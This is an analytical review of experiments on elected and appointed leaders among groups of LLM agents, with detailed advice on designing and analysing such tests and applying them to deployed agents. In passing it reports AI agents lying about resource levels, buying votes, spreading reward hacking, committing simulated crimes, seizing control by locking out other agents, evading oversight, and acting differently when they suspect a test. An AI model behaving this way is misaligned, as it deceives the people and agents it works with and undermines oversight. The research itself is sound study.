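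The penalty made no significant difference to harvests, and elected leaders did not harvest significantly less than randomly chosen ones. The difference between elected and random leadership came from the other members, who kept to two trees in 58 percent of their decisions under an elected leader and 36 percent under a random one, apparently in response to how the leader was chosen.

However, only eight groups had leaders, and the main tests treated members of the same group as independent. The groups that later received a random leader had already harvested more in the second half of the first game. The experiment suggests that an election can make a leader more effective, but members voted only once, so it does not show whether elections restrain leaders.

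### Electing leaders who cannot give orders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added repeated elections to GovSim. Four of the eight agents were candidates, with prompted personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, and the other four voted. In each of up to six cycles, the candidates wrote plans for managing the resource, the voters chose a leader, and all eight agents harvested privately. Only the leader then saw what each agent had taken, and it could lie about these amounts when it opened the group's discussion.

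The leader had no centralized control because it could not limit anyone's harvest or fine anyone. It had only better information than the others and a chance to persuade them.

These are the results for GPT-4o when the prompts encouraged honesty:

| Leader | Runs that lasted all six cycles | Average total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 118 |
| Elected | 63% | 179 |
| Fixed, average of all four personalities | 53% | 167 |
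| Fixed, competitive | 0% | 101 |
| Fixed, prosocial (told to value the group's reward) | 90% | 221 |

Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55 percent more than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. On average, they also did better than groups with fixed leaders, but in the GPT-4o runs a fixed prosocial leader did better than the elected leaders. Elections seem to have helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out, since competitive candidates often received no votes. Elections are most useful when nobody can tell in advance who would lead well.

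The groups with and without elections also had different members. Leaderless groups consisted of eight neutral agents, while groups with elections contained four agents with assigned personalities, up to three of which valued the group's reward. Altruistic candidates took only 3 to 5 units per cycle, less than their sustainable share of 6.25, so they would have helped preserve the resource even without winning an election. A fairer test would keep the same eight agents and change only who leads them.

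### A manager with real power

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave the leader control over the others' payoffs. In their Hierarchical Game, five agents play a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. One agent, the manager, sees what each agent gave, while the others see only the total. In each round, the manager can spend up to ten tokens on punishment and up to ten on rewards, all from its own earnings. Each token spent takes three from another agent or gives it three.

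In the versions with elections, the agents vote for a manager every five rounds. Before each vote, the current manager defends its record, then all candidates make speeches and can privately offer deals to voters. The candidate with the most votes wins. Managers may run again and vote for themselves. The agents can replace the manager, but they cannot leave the group or abolish the office.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Newer models have since replaced all six and may behave differently. In Chen's experiments, for example, most of the older OpenAI models favored their own group after ten rounds together, but GPT-6 Astra split its points equally in 590 of 592 replies.

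Managers appeared to make agents contribute to the common pool much more often. Without a manager or any communication, Grok agents contributed in 16 percent of their decisions and Qwen agents never did. With a manager, Grok agents always contributed and Qwen agents did so 56 to 76 percent of the time. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the manager's power to punish, but the agents with managers could also talk to one another. In a separate experiment without managers, full communication alone raised the contribution rate from 4.5 to 95 percent for Grok and from 0 to 62 percent for Qwen.

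The mixed groups, each containing five of the six models, give a cleaner comparison because their agents could talk in both conditions. With an elected manager, agents contributed something, however little, in 99 to 100 percent of their decisions. Without one, that figure fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the groups that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the group that did not. Having a manager therefore mattered most when the group included a likely free rider.

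### Why the managers stayed

Groups that all ran on the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48 elections (8.3 percent), and in all four cases the job passed between Claude and Grok.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that leadership changes only in groups that mix models, but the sample is too small to establish this. If mixed and single-model groups were equally likely to replace a manager, all four changes would still fall in the mixed groups 16 percent of the time. This calculation also assumes that the elections are independent, but those in the same run share a history. A 20-round run has at most four elections, so the 27 elections could come from as few as seven runs.

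The researchers compare these managers to human leaders who stay in power too long. The managers would be entrenched if they kept power although the other agents wanted, or would have been better off with, someone else. Winning every election does not establish this, because they could have won for several other reasons.

The agents may have been satisfied. When nearly everyone contributes, a new manager can add little, and in a group of copies, a challenger would probably manage the same way. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen, whose agents still contributed nothing in 24 to 44 percent of their decisions under a manager.

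They may also have followed a default. People have a status quo bias, a strong tendency to prefer current conditions even over objectively better alternatives. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) studies how GPT models reproduce this bias. The election procedure could encourage it by presenting one candidate as the current manager and letting that candidate speak first.

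Agents that run on the same model may also judge candidates similarly, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because their votes were spread over several candidates.

The spread of votes suggests that the voting rule helped the manager keep winning. A manager can win with two of five votes if the other three go to different challengers. To win so consistently, though, it must usually have had at least one supporter besides itself. If all five agents had voted for themselves, the program would have broken the tie at random, and the manager would have lost four times out of five.

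An experimenter can test each explanation by changing one thing:

| Possible reason the manager stays | Change to the experiment | What should happen if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agents are satisfied | Have the program make the manager punish contributors | The agents vote it out |
| They follow a default | Have the program pick a new manager at random halfway through | They keep re-electing the new one |
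| They share one model's judgment | Run the voters on different models but keep the same candidates | Managers lose more often |
| Challengers split the vote | Add a runoff between the top two candidates | Managers lose more often |
| The manager uses its power to stay | Stop it from rewarding or punishing voters | Managers lose more often |

The test with different models should hide which model each agent runs on. Revealing the models did not change cooperation in the Hierarchical Game, but it might still affect votes. In election transcripts from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a GPT agent appeals to another as "a fellow Gpt agent" and urges it to join "a unified Gpt front".

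Frequent changes of leader do not rule out entrenchment either. In one simulation in *LLM Economist* (2025), three agents elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, while the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. Counting only changes of leader would miss that the same two agents stayed in control, so experimenters should also record which agents voted together and who gained from the leader's decisions.

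### When office pays

In another version of the Hierarchical Game, the manager received a salary of five tokens per round, or 25 between elections. The salary spread private deal-making from two of the six models to five:

| Model | Deals offered per 100 decisions, no salary | With a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
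| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

When managers had to pay three tokens per round instead of receiving a salary, agents offered fewer deals. This suggests that some agents offered deals because they wanted the salary. But the label "deal" also covers ordinary campaigning, such as a message in which a Claude agent promises to reward those who cooperate and asks for a vote. The researchers have not checked the labels against human judgment.

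The deals were also unreliable, with both sides keeping their word in only 18 percent of those that the researchers could trace from vote to reward. The counts of replaced managers come from groups without a salary, so they cannot be used to tell whether pay makes a manager harder to remove.

Managers could still buy votes cheaply. By spending two tokens on rewards, a manager can give two voters three tokens each, and those two votes plus its own are a majority. A salary of 25 tokens per term could easily justify that expense. To test the effect of salary alone, an experimenter should therefore keep the manager's power to reward the same in every condition, and repeat the test without that power.

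Voters can also judge a manager better if they see whom it punishes and why. Seyedin and colleagues compared public punishment with anonymous punishment. In the anonymous version, only the target learned of its loss, and it was given no name or reason. They counted a promise as deceptive if the agent's contribution differed from the promised amount by more than five tokens or a quarter of that amount.

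| Model | Deceptive promises, public punishment | Anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.4% |
| Grok | 0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Deception rose in five of the six models, but by only 0.3 percentage points for Qwen and at most 4.3 for the other four, and the researchers give no margins of error. Agents could also guess who had punished them, because only the manager had that power. But they lost the public explanation, which had given them a way to learn from the punishment of others.

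### Rulers nobody can leave or replace

The agents in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* had no protection against a bad ruler. They could not leave, vote, punish or talk to one another. Four agents shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each could take up to $30 per round, and the rest doubled, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed for good. In three of the four conditions, one agent acted after the others and saw what they had taken:

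| Condition | Runs that lasted 12 rounds (average of six models) |
|---|---|
| All four agents equal | 90% |
| A boss acts last, with the same $30 limit | 47% |
| A king acts last, with no limit | 23% |
| A king also tells the others how much is in the pool | 13% |

Kings that could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and most models usually understated the size. The title "king" does not seem to explain their behavior, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini acted much as before when the researchers called the king "Agent D" instead.

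Most kings also harmed themselves. Each agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained. If the other three agents take $15 each from a full pool, $75 is left for the king. A king that also takes $15 earns 20 points, and the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, so it can earn 240 points over 12 rounds. A king that takes all $75 earns 25 points and nothing afterwards. A selfish king should therefore hold back until the last round.

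GPT-4o kings did roughly this, and the pool lasted in all five of their runs. GPT-4o-mini kings took an average of $72.60 in the first round and destroyed the pool almost immediately, although the same model had correctly answered every question about sustainable amounts when tested separately. These kings were dangerous more because they failed to plan ahead than because they were selfish.

How the pool was created can affect how much a human king takes from it. In the experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker behind this design, kings took an average of $18.16 when the group owned the money from the start, but only $0.63 when each person started with their own money and chose how much to put into the pool. The possible payoffs were the same in both cases. An experimenter could also vary how the pool is created with AI agents.

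An experimenter could test whether exit or elections restrain such rulers by adding one at a time while keeping the king's powers the same. An election every five rounds, as in the Hierarchical Game, would come too late to stop a king that empties the pool in the first round, so it could restrain that king only if the king took the threat of removal into account beforehand.

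## Designing and analyzing a test with AI agents

The predictions in the earlier sections all need the same kind of test. One example is the prediction that monitoring errors make groups of AI agents more likely to choose a central punisher. People in the Hangzhou experiment seemed to react this way, but there were too few groups to be sure. An experimenter could compare the votes of agent groups with and without errors, but the test has to separate the effect of errors from the effects of chance, prompt wording and model choice, which can change votes just as much.

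### The game and the vote

Five agents play a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every agent either keeps or contributes all 20 of its tokens, and the program then reports each agent's choice. In groups with errors, each report has a 10 percent chance of being false. A much higher rate could hide the effect, because people lost interest in a central punisher when half of the reports were false.

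Each group plays eight rounds without punishment, eight with peer punishment and eight in which one randomly drawn member does all the punishing. The order varies between groups. Members share the cost of punishment equally under both punishment systems, so the two differ only in who may punish. The agents then vote on which system to use for eight more rounds. If they choose a central punisher, the program draws one after the vote, so no agent knows when voting whether it will hold that power.

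The trial periods have to be long enough for the agents to encounter errors. If each report has a 90 percent chance of being correct, all 20 reports that five agents produce in four rounds would be correct in 12 percent of groups (0.9²⁰). Over eight rounds, there would be no errors in 1.5 percent of groups.

Five votes on three options either give one option a majority or split 2-2-1. After a split, the agents hold a runoff between the two leading options, so each group makes exactly one choice. The main outcome is the share of groups that choose the central punisher.

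### Crossing the conditions

A crossed design combines every setting of one condition with every setting of another. Here, the experimenter separately varies whether peers and the central punisher receive false reports:

| | Center's reports accurate | Center's reports 10% false |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' reports accurate | Baseline | Fewer groups choose the center than at baseline |
| Peers' reports 10% false | Most groups choose the center | More groups choose the center than at baseline (main prediction) |

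The main prediction concerns the difference between groups in which everyone receives false reports and groups in which nobody does. The other two conditions help explain the result. When only the center's reports are false, agents have a reason to avoid the center. If they still choose it more often, they may simply associate errors with a need for authority.

The experimenter tests three models from different developers in all four conditions, first with each model filling all five seats and then in mixed groups. In a mixed group, two models have two seats each and the third has one, and the models take turns in the single seat.

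A test needs several models because they can respond very differently to the same change. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. All agents received the same description of themselves as strategic players who maximize their payoff, either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, agents that received the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those that received the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. Someone who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format made no difference.

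Using the same seeds in every condition removes some of the chance differences between conditions. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random draws. If group 17 has the same seed in all four conditions, it tries the three systems in the same order and the same seat becomes the trial punisher. Groups with the same seed can still differ by chance, because a seed often does not fix what a model writes.

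### Wording, order and comprehension

The ballot labels the options System K, System M and System R, and describes what each one does without words such as "authority", "fair" or "free rider". The three options can appear in six orders, and each order appears equally often in every condition. If a model tends to pick whatever comes first, this adds noise but does not favor the centralized option.

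All groups should also read the same sentence stating that reports are correct in 100 of 100 cases or in 90 of 100, with only the number changed. If only some groups read a warning about errors, the warning itself could change their votes.

Before the main runs, the experimenter gives the instructions to separate copies of each model and asks questions with definite answers, such as what each agent earns if all five contribute (32 tokens), whether a member can have contributed its tokens when the report shows it keeping them, and who can take tokens from others under System M. The experimenter uses separate copies because the questions might draw the players' attention to errors in the report. If the copies answer incorrectly, the experimenter rewrites the instructions and starts again.

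Correct answers do not guarantee that agents will use what they understand, as the GPT-4o-mini kings showed.

### Registering the prediction

The experimenter then publishes a dated document that states the prediction, the number of groups, the main outcome and the analysis. It should also state how to handle a run if a model refuses to answer or gives an invalid reply. Otherwise the experimenter could, even unintentionally, choose the outcome or exclusions that make the prediction look correct.

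*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is a good model for such a test. Vaid studied how cheating on programming tasks spreads among AI agents, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each protocol fixed the design, sample size, comparisons and analysis code. It also specified a range in which each result should fall, which is stricter than predicting only "more" or "less". Vaid chose the sample sizes by simulating experiments with previously observed cheating rates, and dated and explained any later changes.

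The experiments were also narrow enough to interpret. In several of them, all agents saw the same record of a teammate's work except for one feature that Vaid varied, such as the label on the teammate's code. A program flagged possible cheating, and AI readers who did not know the experimental condition checked every flag and a tenth of the remaining submissions. In the first experiment, only 78 percent of the flags were correct, so Vaid revised the program, and its accuracy rose to at least 99 percent. The voting test would need such readers only to classify the agents' stated reasons, not to measure its main outcome.

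Vaid's example has two weaknesses that are easy to avoid. Vaid put the protocols in the project's own repository, while a public registry would let outsiders check the dates from the start. Also, five of the six commercial models Vaid used came from OpenAI, and one of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied 80 percent of the agents.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Votes from the same group are not independent, and neither are epochs from the same run of the delegation game. One early mistake can start a feud that affects all five votes at the end.

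Suppose an experimenter runs ten groups per condition and all members of a group vote alike. The center wins in five groups without errors and in seven with them. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if errors have no effect, depends on what the experimenter counts:

| What the experimenter counts | Without errors | With errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.36 |
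| Agents' votes | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 0.04 |
| Votes, if each group votes four times the same way | 100 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 0.00005 |

All three rows describe the same 20 groups. Counting votes makes the evidence look stronger only because it treats copies of one observation as new ones. The experimenter can still study individual votes but has to account for which ones came from the same run.

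A test can therefore have many agents but few runs. Vaid counts each agent once per round, and 9,167 of the 20,111 counts come from 12 networks of 256 agents. Those 12 networks are the sample for comparing two network layouts, and Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect a difference between the layouts. But in the experiments with a prepared record, agents worked separately, so each agent was its own run. These agents still shared a limited set of programming problems, so Vaid compared conditions within each problem.

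### How many groups the test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. For 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, the approximate number of groups per condition is

groups = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of groups that choose the center without and with errors. If errors raise the share from 50 to 70 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 90 groups. For a rise from 50 to 90 percent, it gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.09) / 0.16, or about 17.

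| Rise in the share choosing the center | Groups per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 |
| 50% to 82% | 30 |
| 50% to 90% | 17 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of groups needed. The formula slightly underestimates this number for small samples. An exact test, which is safer when there are few groups, needs about 24 groups where the formula gives 17, and about 103 where it gives 90.

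Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times and treated the run as the unit of analysis. That sample is large enough to detect effects the size of the 76-point gap they found, but it would usually miss a rise of 20 points. With 12 groups per condition, about the number in the experiment with people, a test would detect a 20-point rise only about one time in six.

A pilot with a few groups can show whether the baseline rate of choosing the center is low enough to leave room for an increase. If nearly all groups choose it even when reports are accurate, the experimenter should change the game before registering anything. The pilot groups should not count toward the final result.

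### When there are too few runs

Large simulations can produce vivid results and still say little about causes. The company Emergence AI built simulated towns in which ten agents had to earn energy to survive and could change the rules by a 70 percent vote. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, compare five towns that differed only in the models behind the agents. The crime counts here, which cover violence, theft and arson, come from the company's own report, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*:

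| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| All four models mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 |

The company ran each town "several times" but published figures from one representative run of each. It says that the towns' overall outcomes were consistent across runs and that its observations are not meant as causal claims about the models.

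That consistency could be strong evidence if the company reported the number of runs and the result of each. If every run with one model ended with all agents alive and every run with another ended with all agents dead, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.10 with three runs per model and 0.03 with four.

Some of the company's conclusions need many more runs than that. Emergence AI suggests that agents can learn unsafe norms from other models, because Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the all-Claude town. Akkil and colleagues report that the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. That agent may have learned the behavior from other models, or the violations may have been a rare event that could also happen in an all-Claude town. The thousands of actions cannot show which explanation is right, because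 they all come from a single run of one town.

The drop among Grok agents was larger, from violations in 4.6 percent of their actions in the Grok-only town to 0.4 percent in the mixed one. But each figure comes from a single run, and the Grok-only town died out within four days. Running each town 20 times for a few days would give better evidence about the effect of mixing models than extending one run to a month.

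### Correcting for several tests

The voting experiment tests its main prediction four times, once for each model and once for mixed groups. If errors have no effect, at least one of four independent tests will still give a p-value below 0.05 about 19 percent of the time.

Holm's method corrects for this. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. P-values of .010, .020, .030 and .400 become .040, .060, .060 and .400, so only the first remains significant.

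*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter. In the abundant-fish setting, its law-writing fishery had 40 pairs of runs with the same model and seed, one with laws and one without. The group succeeded only with laws in 12 pairs and only without them in three. The other 25 pairs had the same outcome both times, so they do not favor either side. If laws made no difference, each of the 15 remaining pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen 3.5 percent of the time (p = .035). But the study made six such comparisons, and Holm's correction raised the p-value to .211. Laws may still have helped, but chance remains a plausible explanation.

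The experimenter should plan for the correction. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below .0125, which changes the 7.85 in the formula to 11.15 and raises the number of groups from 90 to about 128. Rounding up to 132 lets each of the six ballot orders appear 22 times per condition. Four conditions with four populations then require 2,112 groups, or 10,560 agents, about half as many as Vaid counts. At roughly 250 decisions per group, the experiment needs about half a million model calls. An experimenter who cannot run that many should drop the two explanatory conditions before reducing the number of groups per condition.

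### Threats that more runs cannot remove

A larger sample reduces the influence of chance, but a misleading prompt misleads every group in the same way. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version updated in September 2026, proposes six requirements for social simulations, whose initials form the name:

- Profile: agents differ in background, values or personality.
- Interaction: agents respond to one another, and not to summaries that the researcher wrote.
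- Memory: agents keep information from one round to the next.
- Minimal control: the prompt does not push agents toward the expected result.
- Unawareness: agents cannot tell what the experiment is about.
- Realism: the researcher compares the results with data about people.

Of 576 simulation studies, only 14 met all six principles, and 91.1 percent clearly broke at least one. The principles are meant for claims about human behavior and explicitly exclude studies of how a collection of machines behaves in its own right. The voting test concerns AI agents, so it does not need human-like profiles or a match with human data. It still has to deal with leading prompts and with models that recognize the experiment, because either could produce an effect that disappears outside the game.

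#### The model recognizes a published game

To measure recognition, the audit gave six current models only the instructions from each study and asked them what the simulation was about and what result to expect. The models answered correctly in 65.2 percent of cases overall, and in about 91 percent for public goods and common-pool games. An earlier pilot with older models found 50.8 percent, but it covered a different set of 39 papers, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

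Larooij and Törnberg (2025) warn in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that a model may reproduce events from its training data instead of generating them from the agents' interactions. In the voting test, an agent might choose the center because its training data includes published experiments in which people did so.

One reproduction in *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests how large such an effect can be. In the original study, agents read labels that identified each agent's friends and enemies, and 60.7 percent of the relationships among three agents ended up matching the pattern that a well-known theory predicts. When agents had to infer these relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 percent. But hiding the labels also gave the agents less information, so recognition may explain only part of the drop.

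The experimenter should give the audit's question to copies of each model, then run a second version of the game with a different story and numbers, such as five warehouses deciding whether to pay into a shared repair fund. If errors raise demand for the center only in the version that the models recognize, the agents are probably repeating a known result.

#### The prompt suggests the answer

In the same audit, six models classified 50.6 percent of the prompts as steering agents toward the result. The prompt in one study of fake news told agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias", and the study then reported that they showed this bias. After the researchers removed the instruction, the share of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56 to 33 percent.

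Less obvious sentences in the instructions can matter too, even if they don't mention cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 cases without that sentence. However, the agents given the sentence worked alone and the others worked in teams, which may also have affected the results.

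The experimenter can find such sentences by deleting every instruction the program can run without and checking whether the effect remains. People who do not know the hypothesis can also read the prompts and guess what the experimenter expects. Models are less reliable reviewers. The six models' agreement with human judges ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

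#### A persona supplies the motive

An agent told that it "hates unfair punishment" will probably vote for whichever system punishes fewer contributors, but that vote only shows that it follows instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* allows such a persona only when the research question is how agents with that trait behave, not how agents behave in general.

The main runs should therefore use no personas. But deployed agents often have assigned roles, so the experimenter can add a second set of runs with the same mix of roles in every condition. Each role should appear as a paragraph in half of these runs and as a list in the other half, because Ye and colleagues found a format effect.

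#### The model suspects a test

Even if a model doesn't recognize the game, it can suspect that it is being evaluated. It might then turn down power or spare other agents to look good. This would lower the numbers in all conditions, but it would bias the comparison only if errors made agents more suspicious. They might, because a program that admits to false reports is unusual.

After the final round, the experimenter can ask each agent what it thinks the activity was for, and compare how often agents mention a test in each condition. Removing the groups that suspected a test from the main analysis would be a mistake, because errors may have caused the suspicion, and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. A better check is to give the tokens real value, for example by letting agents spend them on computing time for a later task.

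None of these questions reveals an agent's actual motives. Larooij and Törnberg criticize simulations validated only by how believable the behavior looks, and an agent's written reason for a vote can likewise sound plausible without being the real one. Changing the suspected cause and observing whether the votes change gives better evidence.

#### Copies of one model behave alike

Copies of a model share its biases, so running more groups with one model makes the estimate for that model more precise but does not show that other models would respond the same way. In groups that mix models, one model's biases have less influence on the vote.

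Errors may have the same size of effect in two models even if the effect is significant in only one. To detect a 20-point difference between the effects in two models, the experimenter needs about 190 groups in each of the four cells, about twice as many per cell as for a 20-point effect in one model.

### Replaying frozen decisions

A full run takes hundreds of decisions, but the experimenter can study the final vote separately. The program saves the exact text that an agent saw just before voting, gives it to other models, and records their votes without carrying them out.

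The law-writing study did this with a law from one of its runs. It crossed five versions of the law with eight models, five seeds, three levels of scarcity, two possible victims and two ways of presenting the law, for 2,400 ballots. Because every model voted on every version in the same situation, differences in the groups' histories could not explain the results.

In the voting test, the experimenter could save a history in which peers punished a contributor because of a false report. A second version would change one fact, so that the punished agent had kept its tokens. If more agents choose the center after reading the first version, wrongful punishment probably contributes to the demand for central control. Other copies could vote after reading only the instructions, to measure how much of that demand exists before agents have any experience.

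Replays cannot show how a group of the other models would have behaved. If one model's agents never punish, they will never produce a history of wrongful punishment, even if they would react strongly to one. The comparison between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol had the same limit. A replay also ends with the vote, so it cannot show whether the chosen center would later abuse its power.

Replays also don't add new histories, so a thousand ballots based on ten runs are still evidence from ten runs. If those ballots all use one unusual law or one dramatic punishment, the result may not apply to other laws or punishments.

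### What would refute the hypothesis

A result that is not significant does not refute the hypothesis, because the test may have missed a real effect. The experimenter therefore has to register the smallest rise that would matter, in this case 20 percentage points. With 132 groups per condition and half of them choosing the center when reports are accurate, these are four possible results for one model, before correction for several tests:

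| Share choosing the center with errors | 95% interval for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 to 32 points | Errors raise demand |
| 60% | −2 to 22 points | Undecided |
| 50% | −12 to 12 points | Refutes a rise of 20 points or more |
| 30% | −32 to −8 points | Errors lower demand |

The third result would not rule out a smaller rise. To rule out a rise of 10 points, the test would need more than 190 groups per condition, even if the observed change were zero.

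The results can also fit the hypothesis but contradict its explanation, for example if peers punish contributors no more often than the center does, or if the center gains just as many groups when only its own reports are false.

A positive result may also hold only under some conditions. Ye and colleagues propose four verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive and inconclusive. If errors raise demand when the cost of punishment is shared but not when the center pays alone, the finding is scope-limited, because cost sharing is a real feature of the situation. If the effect disappears when the same instructions are formatted as a list, the finding is implementation-sensitive and provides little evidence about monitoring errors. The experimenter should decide how to classify each change before the runs, because it is tempting to call an inconvenient failure a limit of scope afterwards.

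## Applying the results to deployed AI agents

Suppose a company's AI agents share a computing budget that is too small for all their work. To predict from the experiments with people whether one agent will end up controlling the rest, the company has to accept four premises:

1. The condition, here a tight budget, shifts groups of people toward or away from centralized control.
2. Language-model agents shift in the same direction.
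3. The deployment really has this condition.
4. The agents choose the structure themselves, and their operators (the people or companies that run them) do not choose it for them.

If the four premises are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of being true, there is only about a 41 percent chance that all four are true. If any of them is false, centralized control may still emerge, but for a reason the experiments did not test.

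### From people to language-model agents

Most people in these experiments were students who played for small sums and chose from a short list of institutions, so the results may not apply to deployed agents. However, the direction of a change is easier to predict than its size, and some directions recur across experiments. A higher fee made groups less willing to choose central fines both in Copenhagen and at Brown University. Scarcity had no consistent direction, because people wanted a leader more after overuse but cared less about rules when the shared pool was small.

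The premise that AI agents react as people do is more doubtful. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 studies that compared language-model agents with people in strategic games, and all 15 reported at least one measurable difference. Agents could still react to changes as people do, even if they start from different behavior. For example, they could choose a center more often than people do and still choose it less when its fee rises.

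Bin Tareaf tested such reactions with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally, both get nothing after a rejection. In a changed version, a player who rejected the offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more points than accepting it. Only one of the twelve models adjusted the lowest offer it would accept to match the new payoffs. Two adjusted theirs part of the way and two moved theirs in the wrong direction, so an operator cannot rely on even the direction of a model's reaction. However, all twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the one that reacted correctly was the only one trained to reason.

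Stronger reasoning models may follow incentives more closely, which would make them more like the selfish players of economic theory. People do not always act like those players. In the Copenhagen game, for example, most human groups refused to pay a fee that selfish players would have paid. An operator should work out what selfish players and people would each do, and rely most on the predictions that are the same for both.

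*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma in large networks, under the same rules as an earlier experiment with people. The groups' overall results could look human even though the individual agents decided when to cooperate using different rules from people. Such agents could match people under one condition and diverge from them when it changes.

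### Whether deployments have these conditions

False reports can be a problem for deployed agents as well as for those in laboratory games. In a game, each agent owns its tokens and the experimenter decides what it sees. A deployed agent spends its operator's money, but different people's agents can already share computing clusters, software release queues and group food orders. Software can log every action exactly, but a false report can still mislead an agent that has not read the log.

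*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how often a request sent to an AI agent is missing from the agent's context, the text the model actually reads. Each member of a group had a personal assistant, and the assistants put together one shared order or booking. One user always had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Among the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the request was sent to the agent placing the order or booking in 94 to 99 percent, but was in that agent's context in only 47 to 67 percent.

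An unread message, like a false report, may look to other agents like a refusal to cooperate. But the two are different kinds of error, and the experiments with false reports do not show whether unread messages make centralized control more attractive.

### Who chooses the structure

In many deployments, developers build in a central controller, so the agents don't choose one. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), each standard coding team had a project manager that divided the task among eight coders, who could not message one another. Training may also push agents toward centralized control. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks, helped make them defer to other agents. Agents with this habit might follow a leader in any environment,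 so if they centralize, that is weak evidence that the environment caused it.

In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game. Naming one agent CEO and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference to the result.

The best defense of the fourth premise is that nobody can appoint a central controller when the agents belong to different people with no common boss, so the agents have to settle conflicts themselves. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, taking control that nobody had granted it. With the model Mythos 5, though, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest,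 and in one the losers handed the program to the winner.

Most non-experimental evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) covers 12 days of activity and finds that only about 1 percent of the links between commenters and authors went both ways. Some agents mostly wrote comments, while others mostly received them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) finds that influence was concentrated around agents that provided technical services. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tracks the network day by day and finds that the most influential agents kept changing.

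These findings are compatible, since attention can be concentrated every day but on different agents each day. None of them shows centralized control, because an agent with many readers cannot bind or penalize those readers. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) adds that nobody can fully verify how independently the agents on Moltbook acted. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a more direct case, an incident during a company's evaluations in which agents evaded oversight. It found that one of roughly 1,200 agents became "a key coordinator and assigner of tasks".

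### When a coordinator helps

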